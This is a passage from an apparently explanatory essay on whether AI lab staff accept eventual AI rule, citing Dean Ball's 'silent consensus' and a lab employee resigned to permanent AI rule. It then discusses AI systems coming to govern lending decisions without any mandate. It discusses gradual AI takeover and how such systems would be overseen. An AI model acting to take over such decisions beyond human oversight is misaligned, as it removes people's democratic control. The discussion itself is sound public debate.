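The executives who spoke up for human control therefore disagreed less than the headlines suggested, and none of them defended the view that Mills attributed to Anthropic's staff. That view may be influential mainly because people are resigned to it, which gives them little reason to look for alternatives. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls it a "silent consensus" that people share because they think it "is inevitable", not because they think it good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who said that permanent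 rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he could see no other option.

Amodei's distinction is hardest to apply to the economy. If one bank lets an AI system approve its loans, it has automated a task, and a builder who is turned down can try another bank. If every bank does the same, AI systems decide which firms can expand and which towns get new houses, although nobody voted to let them govern. An elected government could still set the lending rules, as it does for human bankers, but it would need a way to check whether the systems were following them.
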